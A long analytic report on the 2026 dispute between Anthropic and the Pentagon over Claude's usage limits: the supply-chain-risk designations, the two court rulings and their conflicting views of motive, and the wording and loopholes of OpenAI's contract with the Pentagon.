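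The Act could probably have forced Anthropic to keep selling Claude to the Pentagon. Lawyers doubted it could also remove the usage limits, because it mainly governs which orders a company must take and how soon it must fill them. It does not expressly let the president rewrite a product's terms of use. The regulations also let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or wants something the supplier does not make. Anthropic could have argued that the two limits were among its regular terms, and that a model retrained to do the prohibited tasks would be a different product.

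The government could fairly have replied to the point about retraining that the limits on Claude Gov were in the contract, so the Pentagon could ask for the same model with two clauses removed. A court would then have had to decide whether the Act covers such clauses. Under Justice Jackson's categories from the steel case, the president's power would have been at its greatest if the Act covered them, and much weaker if it did not. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, and the question never reached a judge.

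### Refusal and ban

The Pentagon was already working to replace Anthropic when it sent the company what an official called its "last and final offer" on the night of Wednesday, 25 February. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Michael that day and that the two had a rough framework for a deal within a day.

Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on Thursday. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he said that in a few cases using AI can undermine democratic values or is not yet safe, and that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. That night Michael wrote on X that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted "to try to personally control the US Military", as The Philadelphia Inquirer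 (2026) reported.

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but he gave the Pentagon and agencies like it six months to phase the products out. He wrote that if Anthropic did not help during that time, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with civil and criminal consequences.

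A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. In the same post, he wrote that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed him to impose the wider boycott.

On 2 March Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The Pentagon completed the formal designation on 3 March, but Michael was still negotiating the next morning, when he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

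The emails in the record end on 4 March. That day, according to the government's index, The Information published an internal memo in which Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. The leak can't have helped the talks, but the record doesn't show that it ended them.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much sooner than the Pentagon, whose contract had caused the dispute. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

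The war with Iran showed how much the military depended on Claude. Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, relayed a CBS News report of 5 March or earlier that the military had used Claude in the war after Trump's order. McNamee, citing The Washington Post, writes that Claude was still part of Maven while Maven helped identify and rank targets in real time. Two sources told the Post that the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was ready. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month just to begin the transition (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

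This use was probably within both Anthropic's limits and the president's phase-out period. The military's usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, and Scientific American reported that Claude summarized information for the Pentagon and could not "pull a trigger". If the Pentagon had accepted both of Anthropic's limits in January, it apparently could have used Claude in Iran in much the same way.

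A Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton on 20 March that his service would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Six days later, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic, but she left the Pentagon free to continue replacing Claude by lawful means.

Replacing a model in a classified network takes time. Engineers have to remove it from each system separately, and its successor must pass security reviews before it can handle classified data. A researcher told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Staff also have to learn how the new model behaves, because each model makes different kinds of mistakes. In June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its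 classified systems.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Maven work had moved "months ago". The figures are Michael's own, and he had an incentive to present the transition as quick and easy.

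The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, a story Prensa Libre also published as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The department had planned to finish removing them by the end of August. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, says the removal ran about two months late because so many systems contained Claude. Later that month Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hindered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Sankar was in a position to know because Palantir runs Maven, but he was also vouching for his own company's product.

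The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, may be an exception. In April it began to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with uses in cybersecurity, according to news reports that Lin's order cites. It is unclear whether the agency stopped using Mythos when the rest of the department stopped using Claude.

### Costs and effects

The dispute's main burden on the Pentagon was the time and effort needed to replace Claude, a model it had praised. The replacement took about seven months, partly during a war. The Pentagon always had a frontier model, because Anthropic kept supplying Claude until others could take over. There is no public evidence that the refusal stopped or changed any military operation.

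It is hard to tell whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster. An anonymous official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But he blamed the systems more than the models, because GenAI.mil did not let him build agents or connect the AI to his email.

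Anthropic took a much larger financial risk. Before Lin's temporary order, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the ban. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients with Pentagon ties.

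These are the company's own forecasts for a ban that Lin suspended after a month. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring and its valuation had risen. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had suspended the ban. The actual loss was probably well below the forecast, but Anthropic could not have known that when it refused. Its legal position also remained unsettled. Lin struck down the designation in August, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another that the Pentagon had made under a different law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

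The refusal had some benefits for Anthropic. More than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting it and urging their own leaders to take the same position. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the stance could help Anthropic recruit idealistic engineers before its expected public offering. As with Apple in 2016, principle and commercial interest partly coincided, though Amodei also risked a good deal of money.

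The public learned about the two restrictions, the Pentagon's demand and months of private emails through the press or the court record, and would otherwise have had little chance to see such details about military AI. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. The Pentagon had not retaliated when Google left, but its punishment of Anthropic gave other companies a reason to keep quiet about their objections.

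Officials within the executive branch also disagreed about Anthropic. In early September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios, "We trust Anthropic", and said that the company had "done what we asked". The next day Michael posted that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). An agency that wanted Anthropic's newest models could therefore find support from Commerce for using them, despite the Pentagon's warning.

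Anthropic kept Claude out of two uses that the Pentagon says it never wanted. But the refusal pushed the Pentagon to buy from several companies. Michael said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute. With several suppliers approved for classified work, the Pentagon could now replace any one of them much faster than it replaced Anthropic.

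## Two court rulings on the blacklisting of Anthropic

Anthropic sued over the ban in two courts on 9 March 2026. It won in San Francisco in August and lost in Washington in September. The courts considered much the same facts but applied different statutes and disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted.

### Two statutes and two courts

On 3 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk twice, under two procurement laws. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, as part of the defense authorization act for 2011, because it worried that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack. Just Security describes it as a tailored power to override normal contracting to protect the most sensitive military systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, is part of the Federal Acquisition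 Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers more technology, and the head of any executive agency can use it.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
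| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it |
| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence or military command | Information technology that agencies buy |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Before the exclusion, unless urgent national security needs justify a delay |
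| Which court hears a challenge | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under both laws, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because, as the last row of the table shows, only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, could hear its challenge to the § 4713 designation. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard its other challenges, including those to President Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's declaration that military contractors could not do business with Anthropic.

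The two courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended the measures before her. On 8 April Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In their order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon gets vital AI during a war, and found for the government. They agreed to hear the case quickly, and lawyers argued it on 19 May.

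### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gave her final decision on 27 August without a trial. Both sides wanted her to decide on the written record, according to Roger Parloff, who live-posted the last hearing for Lawfare. In her 59-page order, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything.

Lin first ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. A company claiming retaliation must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that nothing a company says in connection with a contract negotiation is protected. Lin disagreed, reasoning that Anthropic had spoken publicly about how far the government should go in using AI,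 and that also having a contract at stake did not make the dispute a private one.

She relied mostly on officials' written statements for evidence of motive. Hegseth's post of 27 February accused the company of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The entire written rationale for the designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company "began engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

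The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished for it. Lin replied that the Pentagon had also tolerated the two usage limits for two years, and that nobody there had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute.

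Courts usually give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates the public. Lin thought this did not help the government here, because a customer unhappy with a supplier does not normally forbid other companies to trade with it. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

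Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by punishing it before explaining why. The company knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. If the government had discussed its reasons with Anthropic earlier, the company could have corrected a serious mistake. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic's staff swore that the company cannot access a model once it runs on the Pentagon's systems. They said the company also cannot see the prompts and can change the model only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before use. The government offered no evidence against this and eventually dropped its claim.

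The ban on contractors was the easiest part of the case. The government conceded that no statute supported it and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote. She refused because he had never withdrawn the post and could have enforced it quietly by giving future contracts to other companies. The Justice Department had been describing a much narrower ban since the spring. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an article from the law firm Wiley, reports that the department told Lin contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The § 3252 designation would not even stop them from using Claude, under a general license, to write software for a national security system.

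On the designation itself, Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and she saw no reason to think a supplier who argues about terms would turn to sabotage. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

The Pentagon had also broken procedural rules. Hegseth asserted that less intrusive measures would not work, but he did not discuss any, including in his letters to Congress. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

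Lin concluded that the security rationale was probably a pretext. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation, and Hegseth signed the formal finding the next day. Apart from a vendor's due diligence report that did not support the claimed risks, every document behind the designation dates from those two days or from the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but a week later he mentioned only the risk in future updates. A fear of sabotage was also hard to reconcile with the earlier threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, Michael's email about a deal being close, and the White House's talks in April about working with Anthropic on Mythos.

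A judge who reviews an agency's decision has to look for the reasons in the agency's records, and the Pentagon's records contained very little. Michael may still have sincerely worried about a compromised model and written up his reasons late and badly.

Anthropic did lose some claims, including its argument, citing the steel seizure case, that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave Trump the power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected that argument because the company had mentioned the relevant contracting statutes only in passing, and because exceeding statutory authority does not in itself violate the Constitution. She blocked agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliation, and left open whether a president could issue a similar order without a retaliatory motive.

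Four defendants, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration, won on every claim because nothing showed they had taken part. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, won on one claim because they had taken only interim steps.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one on 25 September that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under § 4713. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Rao joined it.

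The decision depended on the word "manipulate". According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on the news site Bot Mutiny, the majority accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude "with noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, even a well-meaning supplier manipulates a product, and denies the customer its use, by building it to refuse some of the customer's requests.

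Anthropic does build Claude this way. It trains the model not to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, for example, and to follow a "constitution", which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. The majority quoted Anthropic's executives on how this training gives the model a character and values. It added that such restrictions had stopped government users "on more than one occasion". In San Francisco the government had relied on only one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The majority also cited the dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which it said had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

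Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch" and could not alter a model already in use. The majority thought this did not address the concern, because Anthropic trains each new version and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Controlling every update would give Anthropic control of the product over a few years.

The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, but the Pentagon worried that a company which felt so strongly about them might one day train them into the model. This is a better argument than Michael's original claim about interference during an operation, though it relies on a prediction. Lin had answered that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides when to install it. Those tests would probably catch a model that openly refused military work. They might miss a change designed to stay hidden, but that is true of any AI company's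 model.

The majority was also more lenient about procedure. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures, and Anthropic argued that Hegseth had not. The majority replied that he was entitled to make "a clean break" and avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude.

Anthropic also objected that Hegseth had skipped advance notice by claiming urgency. The majority held that any mistake was harmless. Anthropic had responded after the Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his mind, so the majority concluded that an earlier chance to object would have made no difference. The majority also rejected the constitutional claim about notice, holding that the need to move fast allowed the Pentagon to hear the company afterwards. Lin had found no urgency on the record before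 her. She had relied partly on an August decision of the D.C. Circuit itself, which faulted the Pentagon for listing Hesai, a Chinese technology company, as a "Chinese military company" without first giving it a proper chance to respond.

The majority agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but it found no connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints this part of the opinion. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a large contract in 2025 even though the company had been calling for limits on AI since its founding. It kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay urged limits on AI weapons, and acted only after he refused the "all lawful uses" term. The majority did not defend the tone of Hegseth's post, but pointed out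 that the post, too, was about the refusal of "full, unrestricted access".

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had misread the statute. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list whose other items include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Judges often read a general word in a list in light of the words around it, and Henderson concluded that "manipulate" covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow. In her view, Congress had not meant the statute to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

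Henderson also wrote that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaces Anthropic will have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". A power that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of government computers would become a way to win contract negotiations. Henderson thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether the exclusion also violated the First Amendment.

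The text gives some support to each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that it chose not to require a bad motive for the others. It also wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in the earlier law. But the phrase is "otherwise manipulate", and "otherwise" normally introduces more of the same kind of thing. Read literally, "manipulate" would also cover much ordinary engineering. Any software company that limits what its product does, and keeps the right to change those limits in the next version, manipulates the product's design and denies some uses of it.

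Henderson's reading seems more persuasive for that reason. All the leading AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, so they all meet the definition as the majority reads it, and the law does little to distinguish dangerous suppliers from safe ones. That leaves the secretary's judgment that an exclusion is necessary, which the majority reviewed lightly.

### How both rulings can stand

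Lin set aside the designation under § 3252, and the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate one under § 4713. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the narrower definition in § 3252. A supplier can therefore be a risk under one law but not the other. Lin's ruling also could not bind the D.C. Circuit on § 4713, because Congress gave that court sole authority to review decisions under that law.

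The findings about motive are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same dispute with Anthropic. Lin found that he was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that he was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The timing cannot show which motive he had, because Amodei's public statement of 26 February was both the refusal and the speech.

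The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different measures. Lin also reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from the military's suppliers. A dispute over one clause in a Pentagon contract does not easily explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor could not use it to run its payroll. It explains the § 4713 exclusion better, because that measure reached only the Pentagon's supply chain.

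The government also gave two accounts of the risk that are hard to reconcile. It told Lin that it feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights, and she took this to mean that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing. Yet on 24 February Hegseth had offered to let Anthropic avoid punishment by signing. If a signature would have removed the danger, the Pentagon cannot have been very afraid of sabotage. The government's best answer is probably that the refusal itself gave it reason to worry about how Anthropic might train later versions of Claude.

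### What the Pentagon can do now

Neither court has required the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers and to end contracts by lawful means. The order stops the government from using the § 3252 designation, from enforcing the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, and from carrying out Trump's order to all agencies. Civilian agencies may therefore use Claude.

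The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, which is most of what the Pentagon could have wanted from a designation. Lin's ruling for Anthropic is still valuable because it protects the company's much larger business with everyone else, but it does not get Claude back into the Pentagon.

Before 2026, a company that refused a contract term could expect to lose the contract, as Google did when it gave up Project Maven. It now also risks exclusion as a subcontractor and an official finding that it endangers national security. It may hear the reasons only afterwards, and it has to bring its challenge to a court that has already ruled for the government. Neither good faith nor openness about its limits will protect it there, and keeping quiet about them would not help much, since the majority treated the refusal itself as the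 reason for the exclusion. The risk extends beyond the Pentagon, because the head of any executive agency can use § 4713.

Some limits on exclusion remain. An agency still has to make written findings, and the officials in charge of its purchasing and its information systems have to recommend the exclusion jointly. A company whose contract terms the agency accepts has little to fear from this ruling, and an agency with no other supplier would hurt itself by excluding its only one. The ruling would also be harder to use against a company that built no restrictions into its product, since the majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, though AI companies can hardly sell a model without any.

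The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. CCIA's members sell to the government and have an interest in a narrow definition, but Henderson had reached much the same conclusion.

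### Rehearing and appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those who have shown no hostility. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and with earlier rulings of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that American businesses could be punished for refusing Pentagon requests.

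Full courts rarely rehear a panel's decision, but Anthropic's chances may be better than usual. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive, and expects it to take this case too. Three cases are a small sample, however. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November, and the § 4713 designation stays in force while the case continues.

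The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, on 2 April. It did not ask for an emergency suspension, and the two sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. According to WIRED, as cited in Bot Mutiny, both final rulings could be under appeal for years. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about Hegseth's motive and the D.C. Circuit does not change its position, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to step in.

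## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement and how its limits are enforced

On 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth ordered that Anthropic be designated a supply chain risk, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI agreed to their use for "all lawful purposes", the kind of term Anthropic had refused, but said the agreement would still keep them out of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If OpenAI's account is correct, the Pentagon gave it the limits that it was punishing Anthropic for requesting.

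OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a blog post from the following day, quotes parts of the contract and lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring of citizens. Anthropic had insisted on only the first two. The red lines are OpenAI's summary, and the contract language it quotes is narrower.

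### The February terms

The first sentence of the excerpt lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". It forbids only uses that were already illegal. The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements, and the excerpt does not identify the protocols or who writes them.

Unlike the red line, the weapons clause bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, explains why this restricts little. As far as its writers know, only Pentagon policy regulates autonomous weapons specifically, chiefly Directive 3000.09. The directive requires designs that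 let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary by weapon or operation. The Pentagon therefore decides when the clause applies. The same condition limits the ban on other high-stakes decisions, and the testing that the clause requires also comes from the directive.

OpenAI argues that the contract refers to these laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting a directive. The published wording only partly supports this. The excerpt gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, in the sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control mentions law, regulation and policy without a date. *All Lawful Use*, written by a lawyer, is very skeptical of OpenAI's reading. In *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about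 AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the policies from changing.

Such policies do change. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. Its replacement requires respect for civil liberties but does not specify how agencies should ensure it.

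The surveillance clause mostly lists rules that already bound the Pentagon. When intelligence staff handle private information, they must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The executive order lets agencies collect communications abroad, including Americans' communications that they pick up incidentally.

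The clause then prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of "U.S. persons", which in surveillance law means mainly citizens and permanent residents. Read literally, this permits monitoring under almost any constraint. EFF, a digital rights group, asks what "unconstrained" means and who decides. The sentence ends by citing the same legal authorities again, so it may add no limits beyond theirs. The last sentence bars using the system for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other laws allow it.

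Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told The Verge that there were "a lot of modifying words" in the sentences OpenAI's spokesperson had given it. Still, putting existing law into a contract would at least give OpenAI grounds to complain if the Pentagon broke the contract, whereas courts have generally refused to let outsiders challenge the president's claimed power to order foreign intelligence surveillance.

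### The additions of 2 March

The deal angered many of OpenAI's users. EFF cites early reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the usual rate, and a boycott helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitting that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI announced that it was adding two sentences to the agreement.

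The first, consistent with applicable laws, bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

Only the published term that mentions commercial data clearly goes beyond existing law, since agencies now buy such data without a warrant. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, welcomed the term for that reason in comments that thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* reprints. Carson had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI, since he co-founded a political action committee that Anthropic partly funds.

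Carson then played an "evil" Pentagon lawyer trying to get around the new sentences. "Surveillance" has a technical meaning in FISA, which the contract cites, and analyzing purchased records falls outside it. "Tracking" suggests following a particular person over time, so a single search for everyone who visited a Tulsa mosque and booked a trip to New York might not count. "Monitoring" also implies continuing activity. Carson thought the Pentagon might argue this way but didn't predict that it would.

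The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another gap. When an agency taps foreign communications and also picks up Americans' messages, the government calls the collection of those messages "incidental", even if the agency knew it would happen. In 2013 a senator asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. He answered no, and then "not wittingly". Edward Snowden's disclosures a few months later showed that the agency did so routinely. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, warns that "intentionally" may make the whole prohibition ineffective unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include results the user could foresee.

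Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, also points to the opening phrase about applicable laws. It could reinforce the ban, or it could limit the ban to what those laws already prohibit. She leans towards the second reading because the rest of the published text also ties its limits to existing law. On that reading, the mention of purchased data would add very little, which seems odd for a sentence that begins "For the avoidance of doubt". Both readings are plausible, and the Pentagon will be the first to interpret the phrase.

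OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the models without a new agreement. Neither of the two quoted sentences contains this promise. Carson told The Intercept (*OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, 2026) that he did not believe the promise was in the contract, because such a term would keep the models out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran.

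Even if the promise is binding, it excludes agencies rather than activities, and combat commands also analyze intelligence. Before the amendment, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, had reportedly told a colleague that the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of federal law that governs most intelligence agencies. Jain replied that this would narrow the use of the models but not solve the problem, because military units working under Title 10 can analyze much the same data.

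### What remains unpublished

OpenAI has published a few paragraphs of the contract, none of which covers OpenAI's right to run safety filters, how it may monitor use, when it may end the contract or who settles disagreements. Mulligan first promised to explain the terms more fully, then told a critic on X that she was under no obligation to share them. Alan Rozenshtein, whose theory of surveillance intermediaries describes companies that resist the government, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would settle the matter. He suggested that OpenAI might know its red lines were "fake", or might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon.

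Some of the paperwork came out in September through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, many of them heavily redacted. They include an amended OpenAI contract dated 27 February, whose "System Oversight" section the government blacked out completely.

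The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section. The government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks, so the absence is weak evidence about either company. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI for using its articles in training, printed OpenAI's statement that the signed agreement contains the company's red lines. The blacked-out section may well support that statement, but outsiders cannot check.

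### A purchase of location data under three texts

Suppose a military command buys a year of location records from a data broker and asks a model to build profiles of the phones' owners. Buying such records is routine. Just Security cites a 2020 report that U.S. Special Operations Command had bought location data taken from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. According to a letter led by Senator Ron Wyden, the Defense Intelligence Agency has told Congress that it buys and searches location data from inside the United States without a warrant.

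The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location history. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended this reasoning to much shorter periods. Agencies hold that both rulings apply only when the government compels a company to produce records, not when it buys them. A bill to close this gap passed the House in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up.

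Ordinary software can already work out where a phone is at night and which other phones come near it. A language model can combine this with unsorted posts, transcripts and reports, and can infer a person's politics from what they wrote. An analyst can then ask an open question, such as who in the data is likely to join a protest. In earlier decades, the cost of paying people to read so much material limited surveillance.

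The answer depends on the text and the kind of profile. The table compares three requests. Its last column covers only the limit on mass surveillance that Anthropic kept in its negotiation.

| The command asks for | OpenAI, February text | OpenAI, amended text | Anthropic's restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles of thousands of Americans who attended a rally | Probably allowed if the command can cite a foreign intelligence purpose | Forbidden on an ordinary reading, though a one-time search might escape | Forbidden |
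| A profile of one named American | Same as above | Forbidden | Probably allowed, since it isn't "mass" surveillance |
| A foreign suspect's contacts, with profiles of any Americans among them | Allowed | Unclear, because the command could call the American profiles incidental | Depends on how many Americans it covers |

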